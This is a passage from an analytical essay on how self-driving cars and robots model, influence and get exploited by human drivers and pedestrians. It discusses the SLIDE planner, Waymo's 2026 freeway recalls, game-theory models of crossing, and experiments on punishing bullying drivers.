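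The last row of the table also shows that the estimate never drops below one half, however often the bus fails to slow, because the car has learned only that its model is bad. To conclude that the driver won't yield, the car needs a second model of what the driver might want. Fisac and colleagues allow for this with a joint belief over $\beta$ and the person's goals, which they suggest would suit distinct modes such as distracted, cautious and aggressive driving. Suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.85 for the driver described above, 0.05 for one who is just as determined not to yield, and 0.10 for $\beta = 0$. The estimated chance of yielding then starts at 0.89 and drops to 0.29 after one failure to slow and 0.17 after two. Google's adjustment for buses corresponds to starting with a larger probability for the driver determined not to yield, so it would work well alongside this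 updating.

The quadcopter turns its belief into a forecast of where the person could be at each future moment. The forecast is a narrow band leading to the goal when confidence is high, but it spreads out when confidence drops, so the quadcopter leaves more room. After adding a margin for wind and imprecise flying, the planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision is above 1%.

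The resulting safety guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the planner judges a whole path by its single most dangerous moment. A path with ten moments at 0.9% risk each passes the test, though its total risk would be about 8.6% if the moments were independent. A person's position at one moment largely determines the next, so the true figure lies between 0.9% and 8.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to catch rising risks in time. Replanning is more reassuring for a quadcopter that can turn away than for a car that is already in another driver's lane.

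They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replaying each one while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. One version of the quadcopter updated $\beta$, and the other two kept it fixed at 10 (always confident) or 0.05 (never confident). When people walked straight to a goal that the quadcopter knew, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about, the updating version generally kept further away from them and reached its destination sooner. In the third setup, people walked to two goals that the quadcopter knew and then to one it didn't. All versions kept similar distances, but the updating one finished several seconds faster.

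The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that they wouldn't have. Fisac and colleagues defend this assumption for a light drone that is supposed to stay out of everyone's way. It does not suit the bus case, where the car had to predict how the driver would react to it. The example above avoids this problem only by giving $Q$ a value that already depends on the car pulling out. Losing confidence also makes a robot more cautious, which in a dense crowd leads back to the freezing robot problem. Stopping was right at the sandbags but may not be for a car halfway across an intersection, so the car needs to check before it sets off whether it will still have a safe option if the other driver doesn't cooperate.

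### Influence with an escape route

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) build that requirement into the planner in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*. Their robot may influence people to any degree, as long as it always has a safe backup.

They start from a reach-avoid game, in which the robot tries to reach a goal while avoiding collisions and an imagined opponent tries to stop it. Let $g(x)$ be positive when situation $x$ is a collision, and let $l(x)$ be zero or negative when the robot has reached its goal. The value of a situation is then

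$$V(x) = \max\Big\{g(x),\; \min\big\{l(x),\; \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H} V(x^+)\big\}\Big\}$$

where $x^+$ is the situation one step later. In the innermost part, the robot picks the action that leaves it best off when the human responds in the most damaging way. The term $l(x)$ gives the robot credit if it is already at the goal, and $g(x)$ overrides everything else if it is in a collision. When $V(x)$ is zero or negative, the robot can reach its goal without a collision whatever the human does.

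A car is in such a situation when it has nosed out a little from behind the sandbags but not into the path of the bus. It can stop, let the bus pass and then continue. If the car is already in the bus's path and moving too slowly to get clear, a bus that doesn't brake will hit it, and $V$ is positive. A planner that keeps $V$ at or below zero can therefore let the car edge out to see whether the bus will make room, but not so far that the car depends on the bus doing so.

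Taken literally, this is much too cautious. The most damaging response a human could make is to steer straight at the robot, and almost nobody does that. Pandya and colleagues therefore consider only plausible human responses. A neural network predicts several courses of action the person might take given the robot's plan, with a probability for each. The robot then prepares for the worst of those with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$.

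In the earlier example, the probability that the bus would not yield was about 0.06. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the car has to keep an escape in case the bus continues, but if $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, it can ignore that possibility and pull out, much as Google's car did. Once the bus has failed to slow, the probability is 0.45, and the car has to keep an escape under either setting. The designers' choice of $\varepsilon$ thus determines how far the robot may depend on other people's cooperation. The robot's belief is also part of the situation $x$, so in training the robot can learn to begin a move, see how the person responds and back off if necessary.

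Pandya and colleagues tested this planner, called SLIDE, on a simulated table with two mugs and two bottles. A robot arm and a human arm each had to reach an object without colliding, and neither knew the other's target. The simulated human preferred a different kind of object from the robot's and would switch from a bottle to a mug if the robot seemed to be going for a bottle. Each planner had 15 seconds to finish from each of 1,000 random starts.

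| Planner | Collisions | Task completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety filter | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Reach-avoid game, any human action possible | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Reach-avoid game, forecasts that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The most cautious robot, which guarded against every possible human action, took about 0.7 seconds longer per task than SLIDE. In one run, it held its arm away from all the objects until the human had moved off. SLIDE reached for a bottle immediately, and the human changed course toward a mug. SLIDE had more collisions, 19 to 14, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The hand-tuned filter did badly partly because its settings ignored the limits of the robot's motors, and Pandya and colleagues expect a better-tuned one to come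 close to the most cautious robot.

Even the most cautious robot collided in 1.4% of runs, although a robot that could reach its goal whatever the human did would never collide. The game has too many dimensions to solve exactly (39 for SLIDE), so reinforcement learning only approximates $V$, and nobody has verified the approximation. Some of the random starts may also have left the robot no way to avoid a collision.

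The researchers then tested SLIDE with humans unlike those it had trained with. With a stubborn human who never changed objects, it collided in 1.8% of runs, no more often than before. In one of these runs, it tried to get the human to switch objects, gave up after a few steps and took a different object itself. With a human who always went for whichever object the robot seemed to be targeting, collisions doubled to 3.8%. The prediction network assigns a low probability to such a human's actions, so the robot has no evasive move ready.

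Modeling influence also helped less when the human was changing objects. Over all the test data, forecasts that took account of the robot's plan cut the range of human actions that the robot had to guard against by roughly a third, but during changes of object the cut was only about 5 to 8%. The human in the experiment was simulated and followed a rule that the researchers had written, so the experiment did not test how readily real people would switch objects or whether they would mind.

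### A police roadblock and closed lanes

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs robotaxis in several American cities. On 6 November 2026, one of its robotaxis came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This leaves an empty stretch of road ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with an accident.

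The California Highway Patrol was clearing debris that day. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video in which the car edges toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. Officers closed the gap, and the car dropped back into line. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. Hogan says the car tried to "blow right by", which sounds faster and more determined than what Potter describes.

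In 2016 the car expected another driver to give way, and the driver didn't, while in 2026 the car failed to act on other drivers' wish for it to stay back. An opening beside a slow vehicle usually means that other drivers can pass, but these officers were trying to keep everybody behind them. The officers got the car to give way by blocking it. It is unclear from the news reports whether the software failed to recognize the patrol cars as police, or recognized them and misjudged what they were doing.

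Confidence-aware prediction might have helped. A driver who wants to get somewhere rarely weaves slowly across every lane, so a robot using this method would quickly lose confidence in its model of the patrol car and leave more room. Hogan reacted similarly on first meeting a traffic break, slowing down and staying behind the police without knowing what the maneuver was for. But losing confidence only makes the robot unsure where the patrol car will go next. If the opening is wide enough, the robot may still judge it safe to pass, because its forecast doesn't account for the officers wanting it to stay behind them. Hogan points out that a robotaxi that got through could end up on a road that police and workers believe is empty.

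The video drew millions of views, but California acted mainly because of a different problem. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November, the day before the traffic break. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson attributes the ban to "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working, and says that the traffic break also contributed.

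In June Waymo had already recalled 3,871 cars after several drove onto closed ramps or into closed freeway lanes, as InsideEVs reported in *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo had stopped freeway trips in May, and it began to resume them on 29 July, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The federal filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the defect to cars that failed to recognize a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Neither cause is a misjudgment of what another driver intends. A better model of people would probably do little to stop a car from driving past a row of cones, so the construction cases are weak evidence about intention modeling either way.

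The DMV's order covers Waymo's permits to carry passengers and to test driverless cars (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo also suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country. The five areas affected are the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

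On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which Claims Journal describes in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns police and other emergency workers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. This problem does involve reading intentions, because an officer who has told a car to stop still wants it stopped after a truck passes between them. The quadcopter of Fisac and colleagues deliberately gives older observations less weight, which is reasonable for predicting a person who may change direction but would be wrong for an order to stop. Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

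The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

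## Drivers and pedestrians who take advantage of cautious cars

Google's Lexus pulled out in front of a bus because its software predicted that the bus driver would yield. People have better reason to expect a self-driving car to yield, since its designers program it to stop for anyone in its path. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies cities and transport, argued in 2016 that pedestrians would realize this and that self-driving cars would then move slowly through busy city centers. Researchers have since looked for signs of this in recorded traffic, on a test road and in virtual reality.

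### Crossing the road as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves, both do far worse. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car that reach a crosswalk at the same time. Today the pedestrian usually yields, even with the right of way, because a collision would hurt the pedestrian more than the driver, and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

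Some invented rewards show how a self-driving car changes the outcome.

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | pedestrian 1, car 0 | pedestrian −100, car −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | pedestrian 0, car 0 | pedestrian 0, car 1 |

If $p$ is the probability that the car yields, crossing is better than waiting when

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-100) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

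Crossing in front of a driver who yields 98% of the time is worth $0.98 - 2 = -1.02$, so the pedestrian waits. If the car always yields and everybody knows it, crossing is worth 1 and the pedestrian crosses every time. A chance of about 1% that the car won't yield is enough to make the pedestrian wait.

A car that always yields loses at chicken because pedestrians know it will yield. The pedestrian moves first by stepping off the curb, and the car's best response is to brake. Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to be a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, and self-driving cars can't behave like that. Pedestrians gain from acting unpredictably, since one step into the street may be enough to slow a cautious car. Self-driving cars could also cut in front of each other, since the other car will brake.

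Millard-Ball doesn't treat this as a disaster. Cities could respond with fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give more streets to pedestrians. Many of the pedestrians who would gain currently yield to cars even when they legally have the right of way.

The 1% figure depends on the value the table gives a collision. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, point out that a real crash is usually millions of times worse than losing a second of commuting time. If the value is −1,000,000, a one-in-a-million chance that the car won't yield is enough to keep the pedestrian on the curb, and few people can be that sure of a stranger's brakes and sensors. However, a pedestrian can hurry or jump back, so a car that fails to yield won't always hit them. Millard-Ball limits his claim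 to places where the car can see far enough ahead and has room to stop.

### Replacing the threat of a crash

A real encounter lasts several seconds, and each side can watch the other slow down or speed up. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) models this as "sequential chicken". The car and the pedestrian approach the same point along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose whether to move one square or two. They cannot steer, stop or signal. Each turn of delay carries a small penalty ($U_{time}$), and a collision carries a large one ($U_{crash}$).

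Let $v_{y,x}$ be the expected rewards of both sides when the car is $y$ squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is $x$ squares away. Each turn is then a small game of its own:

$$v_{y,x} = \text{value of}\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,\,x-1} & v_{y-1,\,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,\,x-1} & v_{y-2,\,x-2}\end{bmatrix}$$

The rows are the car's choices and the columns are the pedestrian's. The game ends when one of them gets across or they collide. The rewards for those outcomes are fixed, so Fox and colleagues can work backward from the end to find the best choice in every position.

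The hard case is a tie, in which both are equally far from the crossing point. A player who always slowed down in a tie would lose every time to an opponent who knew it, so the best strategies are random. The tie ends as soon as the two choose different speeds. If both tossed a coin on each turn, a tie would last five turns in one encounter out of 32. The best strategies are less risky than a coin toss, but Fox and colleagues show that they must leave some chance of a collision as long as the two sides can signal only through their positions. The same is true of the single-move game in the table. If each side goes ahead with probability 1/101, neither can do better by changing, and they collide about once in 10,000 encounters.

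A manufacturer could in principle use this result. If it programmed its cars not to yield 2% of the time and everybody knew this, sensible adults would wait and not be hurt. But a child running after a ball doesn't work out probabilities, and would face the same 2% chance that the car wouldn't yield.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call deliberate crashes unethical and propose replacing them with milder penalties that happen more often. Suppose crossing in front of the car saves the pedestrian time worth 1 and brings a penalty of size $m$ with probability $r$. Crossing is then worth $1 - rm$ on average, so the penalty deters people when $rm > 1$. A fright of size 2 works if it happens more than half the time, while a penalty below 1 never works, even if it is certain. Deterring people in a hurry takes a larger penalty than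 deterring people out for a stroll.

Camara and Fox mention horns and jets of water, but the penalty they explore is entering people's personal space. The anthropologist Edward Hall put the limit of this space at about 1.2 meters. To work out when an approaching car becomes uncomfortable, Camara and Fox compare the distance it needs to stop with the distance it covers while the pedestrian gets out of its way. A car moving at 5 meters per second that reacts in 0.2 seconds on a dry road needs about 2.8 meters to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second takes 1.3 seconds to clear a car 1.8 meters wide, and the car covers 6.4 meters in that time. If the car is between 2.8 and 6.4 meters away, it can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get clear, so the pedestrian has to trust it to stop.

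The same arithmetic limits the proposal, because this car would have to slow to about 3 meters per second to come within 1.2 meters of somebody and still be able to stop. That speed may suit a delivery robot on a sidewalk, but it would hardly suit a car on a main road. The penalty might also lose its effect once people learn that the car always stops in time. Researchers could test this on a small vehicle that Camara and Fox have built from a mobility scooter.

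They also raise the legal problem that engineers have almost no precedent for building a machine that deliberately makes members of the public uncomfortable, even if most people benefit. By Carroll and colleagues' criteria, such a penalty would be closer to coercion than to manipulation, because the pedestrian can see what the car is doing but has not agreed to it.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

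Drivers can take advantage of a cautious car by changing lanes into the space in front of it. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for this in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings made by Waymo's cars. They used 25,906 recordings in which the Waymo kept moving at a reasonable speed. Their program picked out every case in which a driver moved into the lane less than 25 meters ahead of the Waymo or of a human-driven vehicle within 75 meters of the Waymo. They measured the gap from bumper to bumper at the moment of entry.

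| | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the vehicle behind was going 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median slowing of the vehicle behind over the next 2 s | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

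The two-meter difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 5.76 \times 10^{-8}$), and it is nearly as large in the speed-matched comparison, which covers 291 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 1,007 ahead of human drivers. But it is small compared with the variation between cut-ins, at a little over a fifth of a standard deviation ($d = -0.224$). If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap ahead of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time.

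The counts don't show whether drivers cut in on the Waymo more or less often than on human drivers, because each recording contains one Waymo and usually several human-driven vehicles.

Gaps under five meters were rarer in front of the Waymo than in front of human drivers. If drivers were daring the Waymo to brake, these gaps should have been more common. The gaps in front of the Waymo clustered between five and ten meters, with fewer at either extreme. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking prevents the shortest gaps, but they measured each gap at entry, before the Waymo had much time to react.

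In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, the car moving in was at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not closing at entry. The median speed advantage was 6.9 km/h, compared with 3.8 km/h in cut-ins ahead of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them. But the larger speed advantage could equally explain the shorter gaps without any exploitation, since a driver who is pulling away from the car behind needs less room. The speed-matched comparison does not rule this out, because it matched the speed of the vehicle behind, not the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

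The paper also contains some contradictions. In one passage, the Waymo is the faster car. The median smallest distance during the whole lane change is 12.1 meters, which is larger than the median gap at entry and can't be right if both figures cover the same moment. Neither problem necessarily affects the main result, but someone should repeat the analysis before engineers rely on it.

Alhuraish and colleagues give two explanations for the difference. Some drivers may deliberately take gaps that they wouldn't take in front of a person, who might speed up to keep them out. Others may have correctly judged that the Waymo brakes smoothly and reliably, so that a shorter gap in front of it is no more dangerous. Trajectories can't show what a driver was thinking. Even if the first explanation is right, the Waymo lost little, slowing over the next two seconds by about 1 km/h more than human drivers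 did.

The Waymo may also make the short gaps possible by leaving more space in front of it than most people do. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge this, and they recommend that self-driving cars leave at least two more meters when a neighboring car might cut in, which could encourage even more drivers to cut in.

### The same car with a "self-driving" sticker

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to separate people's beliefs about a car from the way it drives. On a quiet road in the Netherlands, the same professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius at the same speeds in every run. In some runs, the car had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. The 18 participants, all men, encountered the Prius while driving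 their own cars.

Participants lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of the Prius as it approached at 40 km/h. They accepted significantly shorter gaps when they thought the car was driving itself ($p = 0.001$). They also left less space when moving back in front of it after overtaking. The car was driven the same way in both cases, so the self-driving label must have caused these differences.

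Partway through the experiment, half the participants read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. Their average gap shrank from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, and the drop from the run just before the message to the run just after was significant ($p = 0.042$). The others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their gaps hardly changed. Each group had only eight or nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase in caution after this warning.

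Lowering a hand is also much safer than pulling out. The researchers had shown the participants how to recognize the self-driving version, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose. But the overtaking was real, and the result there was similar. When the participants followed the Prius, the label made no difference on average, because half of them kept further back from the "self-driving" car and half came closer. Soni and colleagues cite a Chinese field test that may explain the split. In that test, drivers who believed in the technology followed a self-driving car more closely than they followed a human driver, and skeptics left more room.

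### Telling pedestrians that the car will stop

In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022), 36 participants delivered pizzas across a busy street in virtual reality. When a gap of about three seconds opened in the traffic, they could either step out in front of the next car or wait for the road to clear. Self-driving cars always stopped for them, and participants knew this in advance. Human drivers stopped half the time if the participant gestured to them, and never otherwise. Participants knew that human drivers might not stop, but they didn't know the odds. They earned points for each delivery, and in urgent trials they had to cross early to earn a bonus.

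The predicted probability of crossing was 73% in front of a self-driving car and 26% in front of a human driver. Şahin and colleagues then excluded trials in which people stepped out without knowing what the human driver would do, leaving only those in which the driver could have stopped for a gesture. In the remaining trials, the probabilities were nearly equal, at 71% and 72%. This supports Millard-Ball's model, in which pedestrians care about how likely the car is to yield, not who is driving it. But the researchers selected these trials partly by when people crossed, which weakens the evidence.

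Millard-Ball's game has no bystanders. Şahin and colleagues added them, and over all the trials, participants crossed 38% of the time when alone but only 16% when a police officer stood nearby. The officer stopped them in only half the trials, and when stopped they lost only the points for that delivery. A mother waiting with her child made no difference. When another pedestrian walked out first, participants crossed 74% of the time, but that pedestrian also stopped the traffic, so following was safe. A city might therefore discourage people from stepping in front of cautious cars without making the cars less cautious, though using police officers to do it would be expensive.

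Simulated crashes also have few consequences for participants. When Camara and colleagues had 16 people play sequential chicken as a board game, the players seemed to care more about saving time than about avoiding a crash. They collided more often when the winner got two chocolates, the loser got one, and neither got any after a crash. Virtual reality has less of this problem. According to Camara and Fox, people who walked toward each other in a laboratory treated a collision as about as bad as losing three seconds, while people facing a virtual car would give up almost any amount of time to avoid a collision.

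### Drivers who meet a car that always yields

In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analyzed how 50 New York City drivers behaved at a virtual four-way intersection. One kind of self-driving car always yielded, another never did, and a third copied how people negotiate with each other. The simulator matched the car's speed to the participant's so that both arrived at about the same time. Adding up the trials gives the share of trials in which the human driver went first.

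| Who had the right of way | Car that always yields | Car that copies human drivers | Car that never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self-driving car | 72% | 45% | 4% |
| The human driver | 81% | 69% | 5% |
| Unclear | 73% | 60% | 6% |

With the car that copied human drivers, people went first much more often when they had the right of way. But the right of way mattered much less with the car that always yielded, and people usually went first even when it wasn't their turn. Some of them may have gone ahead only because the car had stopped at the intersection and was waiting, which is sensible and may even be polite.

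The yielding car went first in about a quarter of the trials, because some drivers held back. Under the simplest version of Millard-Ball's argument, it would never have gone first.

To see how drivers reached these outcomes, Broaddus and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a driver's acceleration from both cars' positions over the previous few seconds. At the intersection with no clear right of way, in trials where the self-driving car eventually crossed first, drivers accelerated early when facing the yielding car and then had to brake and wait. When facing the other two kinds of car, they slowed down from the start. Drivers could also plan around the car that never yielded. In another layout, they drove on toward it without braking because they could count on it to be out of the way.

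### Where the results disagree

Not all pedestrians take advantage of a self-driving car's caution. Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which 180 people waited longer to cross when self-driving cars were on the road. They suspect that the cars were new to those people, whereas their own participants had been told that the cars would stop. In Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, the virtual car slowed for pedestrians but never stopped completely, and in some scenarios most participants did not expect it to stop.

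These results fit the game of chicken if $p$ stands for what people believe about the car, which may be quite different from what the car would do. Participants crossed readily when researchers told them that the car always stopped, and Soni's drivers took shorter gaps after reading that it was safe. People who know little about self-driving cars have no reason to assume that $p$ is above 99%. The theory therefore predicts that exploitation will grow as people gain experience, which an hour-long experiment can't show.

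In trials lasting several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, driverless minibuses stopped for anything in their way. After a few days, some pedestrians seemed to have learned this and began stepping in front of them on purpose, in some cases just for fun. Camara and colleagues put the rate at about once every three hours, which is annoying for commuters but much less disruptive than the gridlock Millard-Ball imagined.

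## An experiment in punishing drivers who push in

The penalties that Camara and Fox considered apply to a pedestrian who is still in the road. A car could instead give way, remember who took advantage of it, and punish that person the next time they meet. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked out how such a car should choose its punishment and tested the method on people in an online driving game.

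### Why a second meeting matters

Two drivers arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and the one who should wait drives on anyway. The other backs off, since a collision would be worse. The pushy driver gains a few seconds and faces no retaliation if they never meet again. But if they meet every morning, the driver who backed off can retaliate the next day.

The folk theorem of repeated games generalizes this. (Game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anybody had published it, hence the name.) Each player has a security level, the reward they can guarantee themselves however badly the others treat them. If the players expect to keep meeting and care enough about the future, almost any pattern of behavior that gives everyone more than their security level can last, because the others can punish anyone who departs from it. Suppose pushing in gains a driver $g$ today, the punishment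 costs $L$ at the next meeting, and that meeting happens with probability $q$. Pushing in doesn't pay if

$$qL > g$$

Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy of this kind. It cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the other player's last move, so it punishes each offense only once. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980.

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, programmed a strategy called Godfather. When an opponent fails to cooperate, Godfather holds it to its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. They tested Godfather in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Against a learning program that remembered its own last move, Godfather averaged 2.95 points a round, close to the 3 points for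 steady cooperation. Against a learner without that memory, it averaged 1.38, because the learner couldn't connect the punishment with what it had done.

### The cheapest way to limit a driver's reward

Godfather punishes as severely as it can, whatever the cost to itself. On the bridge, that would mean blocking the other driver forever. Cooper and colleagues, who include Littman, wanted a punishment that was severe enough to deter people but cost the car as little as possible. They call it a Stackelberg punishment:

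$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A:\; V_B(\pi_A,\, M(\pi_A)) \,\le\, \theta} V_A\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the car's strategy, $M(\pi_A)$ is the human's best response to it, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the car's and the human's expected rewards. The car is the leader, as in the planner of Sadigh and colleagues. It maximizes its own expected reward, but considers only strategies that leave the human with an expected reward of at most $\theta$.

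In the bridge game, a player earns $0.13 minus $0.01 for every two seconds they take to cross. If going second costs the car two cents, as it does the human, the main outcomes are roughly as follows.

| What the car does | Human earns | Car earns |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the human cross first | $0.12 | $0.10 |
| Crosses first, quickly | $0.10 | $0.12 |
| Crosses first, after blocking the bridge for 18 seconds | $0.02 | $0.04 |

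When $\theta$ is $0.02, the car's best option is the one in the last row. Blocking for longer would hurt the human more, but the car would also lose more.

To compute the strategy, Cooper and colleagues reduced the game to four positions for each car and had the cars take turns, with up to ten moves each. Writing out every possible sequence of moves gives a tree with about 2.6 million nodes. An algorithm adapted from one by Letchford and Conitzer works backward through the tree, recording which pairs of rewards the car can bring about from each node:

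1. At the end of a game, the pair of rewards is fixed.
2. Where the car moves, it can have any pair that is available after any of its moves. It can also choose at random between two of them. A fair coin toss between the last two rows of the table gives the human $0.06 on average and the car $0.08.
3. Where the human moves, the car can only make threats. For each move, the algorithm works out how little the car could leave the human after the alternatives. The human will accept any outcome that is worth at least that much.
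4. Back at the start, the algorithm picks the pair that is best for the car among those that give the human no more than $\theta$.

This differs from solving an ordinary leader-follower game only in the cap in the last step. The method is fast because the cars take turns and the effect of every move is certain. Real traffic involves both simultaneous moves and chance, and either one makes the problem NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve large cases.

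### Twenty rounds on the bridge

Cooper and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant played 20 rounds, steering with the arrow keys. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, and each participant started closer in half the rounds.

For the 18 people in the control group, the self-driving car was always cautious. It waited when the human had the right of way, and it backed off the bridge if the human drove onto it out of turn. The researchers counted it as bullying when a participant entered out of turn and finished first, or kept the car from finishing within the 26-second limit.

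For the 37 people in the experimental group, the car drove the same way until somebody bullied it. In the next round it drove onto the bridge, blocked it for 18 seconds and then finished crossing. If the human behaved, it went back to cooperating. The car also honked when a human bullied it and throughout each punishing round. Without the horn, people hadn't understood why the car acted as it did.

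In the simplified game, a driver who respects the right of way averages 11 cents a round. Bullying a cautious car at every opportunity raises the average to 12. Against the punishing car, pushing in gains the driver two cents but costs eight to ten in the next round, depending on who would have gone first. A driver who pushed in every other round would average only seven cents. A milder punishment should have been enough. With a cap of $0.08, the car would have blocked the bridge for about 6 seconds and cost the driver two to four cents, which is still more on average than the driver gained by pushing in.

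About 15% of participants never bullied the car. Of the rest, 16 were in the control group and 31 in the experimental group, and the car behaved identically in both groups until a participant's first offense. All 16 people in the control group bullied the car again. In the experimental group, 14 of the 31 never bullied it again ($p = 0.0016$), and most of the group stopped within a few rounds. One participant explained that the extra cash disappeared in the next round, when the car went "agonizingly slow".

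In the control group, only 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% called the car's driving fair. Most of them carried on even though they did not think they were behaving fairly. LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes research with a similar result, in which people exploited cooperative machines and reported little guilt. In the experimental group, 73% called their own driving fair and 85% the car's. The car's rating was not significantly lower than in the control group, so punishing people apparently did little to make the car seem unfair.

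Unlike the control car, the experimental car both punished and honked, so some people may have stopped because the horn embarrassed them. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, found that signals alone can have a large effect. Participants drove small robot cars over the internet, heading toward each other on a single road. When they could send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", the share of rounds in which they took turns giving way rose from 5.3% to 24.7%, although the payments stayed the same.

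Those were friendly messages between people, and an angry honk from a machine may work differently. The survey comments also suggest that the lost money mattered most. A third group, facing a car that honked but never punished, would have shown how much the horn contributed. Removing the horn from the punishing car would have been less informative because, as Littman and Stone point out, a threat works only if the other side knows about it and believes it.

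### The car's best strategy is to bully

Without a cap, the car earns the most by crossing first every time, whoever has the right of way. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this, but also write that the car yields when $\theta$ is $0.12 or more. That can't follow from their formula, because loosening the cap never forces the car to accept a lower reward. At any $\theta$ of $0.10 or above, it would cross first.

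The folk theorem doesn't rule out a car that always goes first. The human still gets more than their security level, so the arrangement can be as stable as taking turns. In Littman and Stone's version of chicken, a program called Bully, which never gave way, averaged 3.37 points against the learner with a memory, compared with Godfather's 2.95. Extortion strategies also use threats to claim an unequal share.

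The experimental car was fair because its designers programmed it to cooperate by default and decided what counted as bullying. The algorithm only calculated the punishment. A company that dropped the default, or that counted a driver's slow start as an offense, could use the same calculation to take the right of way from everybody. The car would then be exploiting human drivers, who would back off to avoid a worse outcome, just as the car did in the control group.

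### Strangers, fleets and reputations

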